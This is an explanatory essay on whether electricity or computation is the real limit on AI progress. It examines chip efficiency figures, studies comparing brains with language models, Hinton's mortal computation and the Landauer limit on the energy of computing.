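# Whether energy, rather than computation, is the fundamental bottleneck on machine intelligence

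## What the claim says, and what would make energy the bottleneck

Some investors, engineers and company heads hold that electricity, more than any missing idea about how to compute, now limits how far artificial intelligence can go. The best-known statement of this view comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he spoke about how much power future AI would use and said, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," as Dastin reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*.

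The breakthrough he had in mind was a new source of electricity. *OpenAI's Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, 2024) quotes him more fully as naming fusion, "radically cheaper" solar power with storage, or "something at massive scale". Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and no commercial power station does it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don't Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reports that he also expected AI's demand for electricity to force more investment in sources that burn no carbon. Altman put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021. That financial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word, though it doesn't show that he is wrong.

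The quotation doesn't define "there". It could mean a machine far more intelligent than today's, or machines much like today's used by far more people, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. It is also unclear whether Altman ranked energy above computation. According to notes on his remarks published in the newsletter Ben's Bites, he named intelligence (glossed as compute, the amount of calculation available) and energy as two important "currencies" of the future. If the notes are right, he expected both to matter.

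He asked for a breakthrough in energy supply, a source that makes electricity far cheaper or more plentiful. Exowatt, a start-up he has backed, is one small attempt at this. Its unit, about the size of a shipping container, uses sunlight to heat a block of material, stores the heat, and later turns it back into electricity through an engine. The founder told Sloan that one cent per kilowatt-hour was achievable, when American industry was paying just above eight. If Exowatt succeeds, the same chips will run the same programs on cheaper electricity.

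An energy-efficiency breakthrough, by contrast, is a machine or method that needs far less energy for the same calculation or task. The chip maker NVIDIA advertises one in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* and credits it to storing a model's numbers in 4 bits each, faster links between chips, and software. The figure warrants some skepticism because it comes from a vendor. But all three are advances in computing, even though NVIDIA measures the gain in work per watt. So anyone who says the next breakthrough must come in energy, and means efficiency, is in effect saying it must come in computing.

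### From joules to operations

Energy is an amount, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts for a whole day uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours, or about 60 million joules. The distinction matters here because "a 20-watt brain" describes power, and we can compare it with the energy used to build a language model only if we know how long the brain ran.

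The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. AI systems use them for training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

One identity connects these quantities:

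operations done = power × time × operations per joule

Power in watts multiplied by time in seconds gives energy in joules, and energy multiplied by operations per joule gives the number of operations. This relationship is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 8.6 × 10^14 joules, or 240 gigawatt-hours. At 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, a figure explained below, that gives about 1.4 × 10^27 operations if the chips run at their advertised peak throughout, which they never do. To double the total, the operator can double the power, run for 200 days, or install machines that are twice as efficient.

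Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, uses the same relation to forecast power demand in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report it worked on with EPRI, the power industry's research institute. Compute for the largest training runs has grown by 4 to 5 times a year. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 1.4 times a year, and runs have lengthened by 1.26 to 1.5 times a year. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for the chips and by 1.4 again for the longer runs gives expected power growth of about 2.3 times a year, close to the measured trend of 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, extra power explains only about half of the increase in compute, and better chips and longer runs explain the rest.

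The identity covers only the number of operations, but a model's performance also depends on its data and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Two laboratories could use the same amount of energy on the same chips and produce models of very different quality.

### Reference figures

The human brain uses about 20 watts, by the usual estimate. Researchers disagree about how many operations it performs on that power, and even about what should count as an operation.

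For machines, we can use the manufacturers' specifications, with some care. NVIDIA lists its H100, a 2022 chip often used as a yardstick, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second on up to 700 watts. According to a footnote on the data sheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a fixed pattern of zeros in the model that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. Without sparsity, the "dense" rate is half as high, about 10^15 operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 700 watts.

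For a rack of 72 of its later Blackwell Ultra chips, NVIDIA gives 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. This figure again assumes sparsity, according to the copy of the specifications in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, so the dense rate is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. NVIDIA states a maximum power of 1,400 watts per chip. For Rubin, the current generation, NVIDIA gives figures for a whole site, with 40,000 chips running on 100 megawatts.

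| Machine | Power | Dense 16-bit operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | about 20 W | disputed | disputed |
| H100 | 700 W (chip alone) | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W (chip alone) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| Rubin | 2,500 W (chip's share of a whole site) | 4.0 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^12 |

The last column understates how much chips have improved since 2022, because the Rubin figure covers cooling, networks and everything else on the site, while the other two cover the chip alone. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%. If that share held for a site full of H100s, the H100 would perform about 0.6 × 10^12 operations per joule of site energy, and Rubin would perform nearly three times as many.

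Measuring performance with 16-bit numbers leaves out a larger gain at lower precision. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit rates rose by a factor of about 3.5 over the previous generation, while its 16-bit rate rose by a factor of only about 1.6. By NVIDIA's figures, the same 100-megawatt site performs 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule when it trains with 4-bit numbers, almost nine times its 16-bit rate. How much of this gain is useful depends on how well a model tolerates the lower precision, which is a question about algorithms. All these figures are also peak rates, and NVIDIA notes that memory and communication between chips limit modern workloads along with arithmetic.

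### When an input binds

The bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while all others stayed fixed. Even an essential input is not the bottleneck if there is a surplus of it. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI*, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School calls energy "necessary but not sufficient" for artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as a person. That is surely right, but chips and data are necessary too, so we can't identify the bottleneck from necessity alone.

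Chips enter the picture because a site can only use power that it has machines to receive. Its compute is therefore the running time multiplied by the smaller of two quantities:

power available × operations per joule

chips available × operations per second per chip

Suppose the 100-megawatt site has received only 20,000 of its 40,000 Rubin chips. Chips are the bottleneck, because half the site's power is unused and more power would add no computation. Once all 40,000 chips are installed, power becomes the bottleneck, because the site has no power to run more chips. Price is a poor guide to which case holds, because the lack of a grid connection can stop a project even when electricity is a small share of its total cost.

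The operator of the full site can double its output either by finding another 100 megawatts or by replacing the machines with ones that perform twice as many operations per joule. The energy and computation bottlenecks therefore overlap, because a shortage of energy is always relative to some machine, and a more efficient machine relieves it. An advocate of the energy claim can fairly reply that efficiency gains have not kept up with demand. Epoch AI finds that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year and that demand for compute grows faster. This is a reason to expect electricity use to keep rising, but it does not show whether electricity is scarcer than chips at a given moment.

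### Three versions of the claim

People who call energy the bottleneck may mean quite different things, and the differences decide what evidence is relevant.

In the physics version of the claim, the laws of nature forbid much more intelligence per joule. If so, better machines would offer little, and only a larger supply of energy would help. Physics does set at least one relevant limit, the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. But intelligence per joule also depends on how many operations a task takes, and a better algorithm can lower that number on the same chip. Someone defending the physics version would therefore have to show that machines are close to the limit on both the energy per bit and the number of operations. Efficiency gains that tapered off as chips approached the Landauer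 limit would support this version. A wide gap between present machines and that limit would count against it, as would any system, living or built, that did the same work on far fewer joules.

The scarcity version of the claim is that electricity is now the hardest input to AI to get. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that "Power is THE binding constraint" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes a more careful case. It extrapolates past growth to 2030, when the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts. According to the paper, the industry can probably find the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. The paper adds that companies may escape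 the limit by spreading a training run over several places.

Finished chips sitting idle for lack of electricity would be good evidence of scarcity, as would firms paying far above the ordinary price to get power a year sooner. Powered buildings sitting empty for lack of chips would be evidence against it. The answer can vary by year and region. Samila locates the shortage in reliable capacity "at the right place and the right time" rather than in the overall supply, and Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, likewise argues that America has the electricity but struggles to deliver it. If they are right, the scarcity version could be true without Altman's conclusion following, because wires, transformers and permits are slow to arrive but don't have to be invented.

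The different-machine version starts from the brain. A person thinks on about 20 watts, while a large data centre draws 100 megawatts, as much as five million brains. Its proponents conclude that today's computers must be the wrong kind of machine and that we need a more efficient one, perhaps a neuromorphic chip, which copies features of nervous systems such as sparse signals and memory placed beside calculation. This version contradicts the physics version, because if the brain does the same work on a tiny fraction of the energy, then physics permits far more intelligence per joule than present machines achieve.

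Comparing the power draw of a brain with that of a data centre or a chip is informative only once the energy is divided by the work done. A data centre serves a great many people at once, whereas one H100 draws only as much power as 35 brains. An efficient brain would prove that a more efficient machine is possible, but not that AI needs one. If electricity were abundant, an inefficient machine might achieve the same results. The argument must therefore also assume, as the scarcity version does, that there will not be enough power for the inefficient route.

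Measurements could still provide substantial evidence on this question. The case for a different kind of machine would be stronger if people used far less energy than computers to do the same tasks equally well, if ordinary chips stopped improving while most of that gap remained, and if brain-like hardware then matched the chips' results using much less energy. Steady progress on ordinary chips would weaken the case, as would tasks on which a language model already uses less energy than a person.

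## Conceptual argument: are brains and language models the same kind of machine?

The case for a different machine assumes that brains and today's computers differ in kind. Another argument for the energy claim assumes the opposite, and tries to get from there to electricity by logic alone. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The brain computes.
2. A language model computes.
3. General-purpose computers can all compute the same functions, given enough time and memory.
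4. So no kind of computation is missing from today's machines.
5. So what they are missing is a resource.
6. That resource is energy.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and the later steps are supposed to follow from them. People dispute the premises, but most of the problems are in the later steps.

### What the premises need

Step 1 relies on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. On this view, anything that processed signals the way neurons do would also think, whatever it was made of. Step 2 is hardly controversial. A language model is a long list of numbers and a recipe for multiplying and adding them to produce a probability for each possible next word.

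Step 3 combines a theorem with a thesis. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other when given a description of it. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a definite procedure. Nobody can prove this, because "definite procedure" is an informal notion, but all the serious attempts to make it exact have produced the same class of functions.

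A brain isn't a person following a procedure, though, so the argument needs the stronger, physical version of the thesis, on which a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as closely as we like. Roger Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), proposing that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate. No experiment has found such physics at work in the brain, and it seems reasonable to grant the premise.

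The premise establishes less than it appears to, because a computer's universality doesn't extend to every program that runs on it. The usual design for a language model, the transformer, passes each word through a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of work before it produces the next word. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), proved that letting such a model write out intermediate steps widens the range of problems it can solve. With enough written steps, the range covers every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof shows that some setting of the model's parameters could solve such a problem, but not that training would find that setting.

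### From "can compute" to "lacks only energy"

Step 4, that no kind of computation is missing, may mean either that our computers could run the right program if they had it or that we already have that program. Only the first follows from the premises. A desktop computer from 1995, given enough added storage and time, could have run any of today's language models, but nobody had one to run, and no amount of electricity would have produced one. Researchers who think that language models lack key ideas can therefore accept all three premises.

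Equal computability also doesn't imply equal efficiency. For example, one simple way to sort a million numbers is to find the smallest, move it to the front, and repeat the search on the rest. This takes a million passes over a list of up to a million numbers, or about 10^12 steps if we ignore a factor of two. Merge sort instead splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece holds one number, then merges the pieces back together in order. Rebuilding the list takes twenty rounds of merging, because doubling one twenty times gives about a million, and each round handles a million numbers. The total is about 2 × 10^7 steps, 50,000 times fewer than the simple method.

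Both methods compute the same function on the same machine. Suppose the machine performs a billion steps a second and draws 100 watts. The simple method then takes 17 minutes and 100,000 joules, while merge sort takes a fiftieth of a second and 2 joules. Matching that speed with the simple method would take 50,000 such machines drawing 5 megawatts. Someone who knew only the simple method could honestly report that energy was the bottleneck on sorting. The gap between the methods grows with the size of the list, reaching about 33-million-fold for a billion numbers.

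Mathematicians have proved that sorting a million numbers by comparing them takes at least about 1.85 × 10^7 comparisons in the worst case, so merge sort has almost no room for improvement. There is no such proof for tasks that require intelligence, such as learning a language or planning a project. Today's methods for these tasks might be close to the best possible or 50,000 times worse, and we can't tell which from the argument's premises.

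Even if we have the right program and lack only a resource, that resource need not be energy. The resources in step 3 are time and memory. Energy comes in only once we pick a physical machine, and that machine also needs chips. Memory can run short even when energy doesn't. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so an operator needs at least 25 of them just to hold the model. A program that learns also needs data, and extra power won't produce more human-written books, though it can run models that generate practice material. Step 6 therefore needs evidence that energy is scarcer than all these other resources. That is the scarcity version of the claim, and it doesn't depend on whether brains are computers.

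### The argument in reverse

The premises better support the opposite conclusion. The brain produces human intelligence on about 20 watts, so if it is a computer, 20 watts is enough for some machine of this general kind. A single H100 already draws far more, so whatever the brain has that the chip lacks must lie in how the brain is organised, meaning its program, its wiring or the devices it is made from, rather than in a larger supply of energy. Nobody yet knows whether the brain uses fewer operations or less energy per operation, but either would be a difference in organisation.

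An advocate of the energy claim can reasonably reply that the brain proves an efficient organisation exists but doesn't show how to build it. Evolution took more than 500 million years of nervous systems to find it, and the brain's 20 watts don't account for that search. Engineers do have a fairly reliable way to improve models by using more computation. If the brain's organisation is out of reach for decades, using more energy is the quicker route, even if it is wasteful. The search for a better organisation also uses a lot of power, because researchers test new ideas by training models.

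All of that may be true, but it is no longer an argument from the nature of computation. It is now an argument that energy can substitute for an idea we don't have. Whether it is a good substitute is an empirical question, which depends on how much capability extra energy adds compared with better methods. Accepting the reply also means giving up the stronger reading of step 4, because it implies that there is a better way to organise the computation that we haven't found.

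### Brain recordings as evidence of likeness

Both the argument and its reversal assume that brains and language models are not fundamentally different. The most direct evidence for this comes from experiments in which a model's internal numbers predict brain activity. A volunteer listens to or reads a story while a machine records their brain activity. Researchers feed the same text to a language model and record the numbers each layer computes for each word. They fit a linear equation to part of the data to predict the brain recording from these numbers, then test its predictions on the rest. The "brain score" is the correlation between the predicted and actual recordings, or a related measure of fit.

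Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters, matched the recordings best. On one dataset, it accounted for all the variation not attributable to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, too, processes language by predicting.

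A year later Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested prediction more directly. Fifty people guessed each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a half-hour podcast before seeing it. They were right 28% of the time, and the words they guessed easily were mostly the ones to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (a correlation of 0.79). Nine epilepsy patients, with 1,339 electrodes between them, then listened to the podcast without being asked to guess. Their brain activity carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began to say it. Goldstein and his colleagues concluded that brains and models both predict the next word, calculate how unexpected the actual word was, and represent words by their context. They also wrote that brains and models process words through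 different internal mechanisms, which people tend to leave out when they cite the paper as evidence that the two are alike.

In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the two systems go through similar stages in a similar order. They matched each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers to the moment when that layer best predicted the patients' brain activity. In a region that includes Broca's area, which is central to language, deeper layers matched later activity, with a correlation of 0.85. The pattern held in two other language regions but not in one close to the early auditory cortex.

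*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from magnetic brain recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. Across nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of its best match averaged 0.99. The correlation appeared even in models that aren't transformers and was absent before training. In a family of models that differed only in size, it rose from a non-significant 0.44 at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. Three listeners is a small sample, and a very high correlation is easier to get from nine layers than from hundreds of independent observations. But the order probably isn't an accident of the method, because it emerges with training and size.

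### The critiques

Some of the best-known results have not held up well. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used, and the same group later published a fuller, peer-reviewed analysis. The problem was that earlier researchers had shuffled their data, so some sentences from a passage were used for fitting and others for testing. Brain activity changes slowly, and two recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading.

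In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a dummy model that contains no language and encodes only that nearby moments are similar. With shuffled data, the dummy did as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets, and on the largest it accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. When they held out whole passages instead, the dummy's score fell to zero, as it should, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed clearly above zero.

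The group also tested the finding that models score well before any training, which some had taken as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. In the dataset of short passages, Feghhi and colleagues traced this result to sentence length and position in the passage. For trained models, those two features and fixed word meanings explained most of the score, and sensitivity to context added only a little. Hadidi and colleagues say that many studies avoid these mistakes, so their paper is not a critique of the whole field. They also confirmed that models that use context score higher than fixed word meanings on all three datasets.

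Even if a real correspondence survives, it's unclear what it means. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the layers of a language model that best predict upcoming words match the brain less well than other layers do. They think the models match the brain because they capture a wide variety of facts about language, and that the brain and the model need not share the goal of prediction. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, confirmed in 304 listeners that model activity maps onto brain activity, but proposed that the brain predicts over several timescales at once while the models learn to predict nearby words.

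*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The language models predicted activity in much the same regions in all three languages. But their early layers did about as well as the late ones nearly everywhere, with no orderly progression from simple brain regions to complex ones. Representations that used context did not consistently predict activity better than a fixed list of word meanings, which differs from what Hadidi's group found.

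This does not necessarily contradict the results on the order of processing, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Yang's team took one scan every two seconds to find where each layer matches the brain, whereas the order that Raugel's team found unfolds within fractions of a second. Yang's main model also reads in both directions and received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words. Raugel's team found that the time order weakens in models that read both ways and vanishes when a model has no context. These choices may partly explain the negative result, although two models that read only forwards also showed no simple progression in Yang's data.

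The most negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), a single-author preprint. Jia required every comparison to pass several tests at once. For example, a model had to beat scrambled versions of itself and reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain recordings. None of the 146 comparisons passed. Tests this strict might fail everything, so Jia also tried them on brain data in place of a model. On one dataset, recordings from different sessions matched on all nine measures of the pattern of similarities. On another, recordings from different people matched on none of the nine, so a language model's failure on that dataset is weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

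Newer evidence also favours the models. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations hold under new measures of similarity and are specific to models trained on human language. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, went beyond correlation by deliberately making some models bad at matching brain activity. These models did substantially worse on language tasks than otherwise similar models that matched it well. This suggests that brains and models rely on some of the same information. It doesn't show that they process it in the same way, since removing from a model whatever the brain encodes about language may simply remove knowledge of language.

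On balance, the recordings support the modest claim that trained models represent some of the same things about language as the brain does, and perhaps build them up in a similar order. Even a perfect match in these respects would settle little about the energy claim. Two sorting methods produce the same ordered list, so comparing the lists would not reveal that one method did 50,000 times as much work as the other.

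### Arguments for a fundamental difference

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for thought. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet, and asked why a simulation of understanding should really understand. The standard answer is that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated addition is an addition, and a game of chess between two programs is a game of chess. The rainstorm example alone can't settle whether thinking is like rain, as Searle held, or like addition, as computationalists hold.

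A decade later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he challenged step 1. He argued that nothing in physics makes a process a computation. Somebody has to interpret it as one, and with enough ingenuity we could read a program into the molecules of a wall. David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right steps for *other* inputs, which a wall would not. If Chalmers is right, whether the brain computes is an ordinary scientific question.

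Searle's objection gives little support to either side of the energy dispute, because the dispute is about what machines can do, and he was willing to suppose that a machine might behave exactly as if it understood. If he was right that machines lack real understanding, supplying more electricity would not change that.

Biological computationalism holds that the brain computes, but not in the way a digital machine does. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru set out the view in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025). They argue that discrete events in the brain, such as nerve impulses, are bound up with continuous chemical and electrical changes. Processes at every scale, from single molecules to the whole brain, shape one another, so software and hardware can't be cleanly separated. They also argue that a tight energy budget has influenced how the system is arranged.

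Milinkovic and Aru are mainly concerned with consciousness, and a machine might solve problems without it. A critic can add that digital computers routinely approximate continuous processes, as in weather forecasting, to whatever precision the job requires. If so, what they describe affects the resources needed to reproduce the brain's computation, not whether a computer can do it. They also attribute the brain's organisation to a shortage of energy, which gives little reason to think that machines need an abundance of it.

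Brains and language models differ most measurably in how much language they learn from. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, a child can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

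The comparison is a little unfair to the model. Children also learn by seeing, touching and talking with people, and no child learns law, computer programming and dozens of languages, as the model does. Children may also have a head start, since linguists long held that the core of language is innate, though the review *Brain-AI convergence* describes recent work that disputes this. Warstadt's team ran a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, and found that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions. The competition tested language rather than general knowledge, so much of the extra text may go toward learning about the world. Still, people appear to learn far more from each word than models do.

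This gap directly affects energy use. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 3.1 that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 7.5 gigawatt-hours on H100 chips running at peak efficiency, counting the chips alone. If a model of the same size could learn as much from 100 million words, training would take about 64 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars. The saving would come entirely from a better way of learning, but nobody knows how to do this, and it may be impossible for a model that has to acquire so much knowledge.

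### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gives a more useful account of how brains and language models differ. Engineers build digital computers so that any two running the same program do exactly the same thing. A model's knowledge can therefore survive the loss of any particular chip, because its parameters work equally well on another. Making computers behave identically also takes energy, because each transistor has to switch fully on or off so that tiny differences between devices don't affect the result.

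In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton considered giving up the separation of software from hardware. A machine could represent a neuron's activity as a voltage and the strength of a connection as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through a component. The physics of the circuit would then do the multiplying and adding, without the many switching operations a digital chip needs. No two circuits would be quite alike, and each would have to learn to use its own quirks, so what one had learned would be useless to another and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this mortal computation and thought it might be the only way to run a model with a trillion connections on a few watts.

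Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, develop the idea and suggest that it may be necessary for human-level AI. They trace much of the waste in ordinary computers to the separation of memory from processor, and say that moving data between the two takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips are one attempt to avoid moving so much data. The blog post *The energy demands of computing, human brains vs. LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about the brain, where each neuron both stores and processes information, and argues that digital machines spend their energy on, in effect, simulating the brain's physical structure. That last claim goes too far, because a language model multiplies large tables of numbers and does not simulate neurons, but moving those numbers does use a lot of energy.

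In lectures since 2023, Hinton has argued that digital computation is better than mortal computation wherever energy is cheap, because identical digital copies can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each read different material and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy benefits from what all of them have read. For a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange can carry a trillion numbers. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries roughly a hundred bits.

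Hinton's trade-off gives energy a clearer role than the six-step argument does. Cheap electricity favours machines that can copy and share their knowledge. If power became scarce enough, machines that use little of it might be worth having even though they can't be copied. Altman's breakthrough in energy supply would therefore strengthen the case for building more of the machines we already have. The mortal route is held back by the lack of a suitable training method rather than by power. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards from a model's errors to adjust each parameter. It needs an exact description of the calculation that produced those errors, which isn't available for a circuit full of unknown quirks. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm partly to avoid this problem, and reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as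 well on several of the small problems he tried.

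## Physical theory: the least energy a computation needs

Hinton argued for mortal hardware because digital chips use extra energy to make every transistor switch cleanly. The physics version of the energy claim can be true only if little of that extra energy can still be saved. We can check this by comparing a real chip's energy use with the Landauer limit.

### Deriving the Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the limit in 1961. A simple way to derive it is to imagine a bit stored as one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, whichever side it started on. This can be done by removing the partition, slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half, and putting the partition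 back.

The molecule resists the piston by bouncing off it. A gas of one molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work needed to halve the volume gives

work = kT ln 2

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The molecule's own energy depends only on its temperature, which the surroundings hold steady, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules and the limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

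Any device that erases a bit must release a minimum amount of heat because, under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and an erased bit has none. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

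Cooling a computer below room temperature lowers the limit given by the formula, but it doesn't reduce the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. At 30 kelvins the limit is a tenth of what it is at 300 kelvins. Even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move one joule of heat from 30 kelvins up to 300, so the total is the same.

### How far an H100 is from the limit

At its peak rate, an H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, which is about 250 million times the limit for erasing one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because an operation has to erase more than one bit. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases N bits in an ideal design and up to N log₂ N in a more realistic one. For 16-bit numbers that is 16 to 64 bits, which reduces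 the ratio to between 4 million and 15 million.

Takahashi also gives the energy of a single transistor switching as about 10^-17 joules, some 3,500 times the limit. By that figure, one H100 operation uses as much energy as 70,000 switchings. This comparison is rough, because the figure dates from 2017 and much of a chip's energy goes to memory and wires. But it suggests that the gap is the product of two factors of similar size. Each switching uses thousands of times the minimum energy, and the chip uses the energy of 1,000 to 4,000 switchings for every bit the operation has to lose.

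If engineers could reach the Landauer limit, a machine could do the work of 100 megawatts of H100s on 7 to 26 watts. The limit therefore doesn't support the physics version. Defenders of that version have to argue that the practical minimum is much higher.

### Speed, noise and wires

There are good reasons to think that chips, which switch in a fraction of a nanosecond, need more than the minimum energy. The derivation of that minimum assumes a piston that moves infinitely slowly, whereas a fast one heats the gas and needs more work.

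Heat also disturbs stored bits. To keep a 0 from turning into a 1, engineers put an energy barrier between the two values, and the chance that thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(-E/kT). A barrier equal to the Landauer limit fails half the time. An electronvolt, the usual unit for these energies, is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or about 56 times the limit. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about 2% of the time, and a barrier of 1 electronvolt fails about once in 6 × 10^16 attempts. At that rate, a chip with ten billion transistors that each switched a billion times a second would make about 160 errors a second. Raising the barrier to 1.5 electronvolts would cut that to about one error every 18 days.

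Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, cites several published estimates that put the minimum energy for an ordinary transistor in this region, in his answer to DaemonicSigil in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). According to Cannell, the engineer Ralph Cavin derived a minimum of about 1 electronvolt per bit. On Takahashi's figure, transistors then used about 60 times this minimum. If all of the 1.4-fold yearly improvement that Epoch AI measures came from reducing the energy per switching, chips would reach the minimum in about 12 years. Further gains would have to come from fewer switchings per operation or fewer operations per task.

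The Landauer limit also leaves out the energy needed to move data. Sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire, and an ordinary circuit then loses that energy as heat. Cannell estimates this energy at about 10^-13 joules per bit per millimetre for a 1-volt signal. At that rate, moving one 16-bit number a single millimetre takes more than twice the energy that an H100 uses for a whole operation. Chips can use less energy per operation than this only because they use each number many times after fetching it.

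### Computing without erasing

Landauer's rule applies to erasing information, and a computer can in principle calculate while erasing very little. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has lost the information about which it was. A reversible gate loses no information. One such gate leaves the first bit unchanged and flips the second whenever the first is 1. Applying it twice restores the original pair, so Landauer's rule sets no minimum on the heat it gives off.

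Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can run this way. The machine calculates forwards and keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer, then runs backwards to return its working memory to blank. Only the answer and the original input are left, so the method saves the most energy when a long calculation produces a short answer. It needs extra memory and roughly twice as many steps.

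*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proves that a reversible machine with a supply of blank memory can record any number of bits while giving off as little heat as we like. But the heat approaches zero only as the time taken grows without limit, and blanking the memory beforehand takes energy. When the paper includes that energy, the Landauer limit applies again to any machine that keeps reusing its memory.

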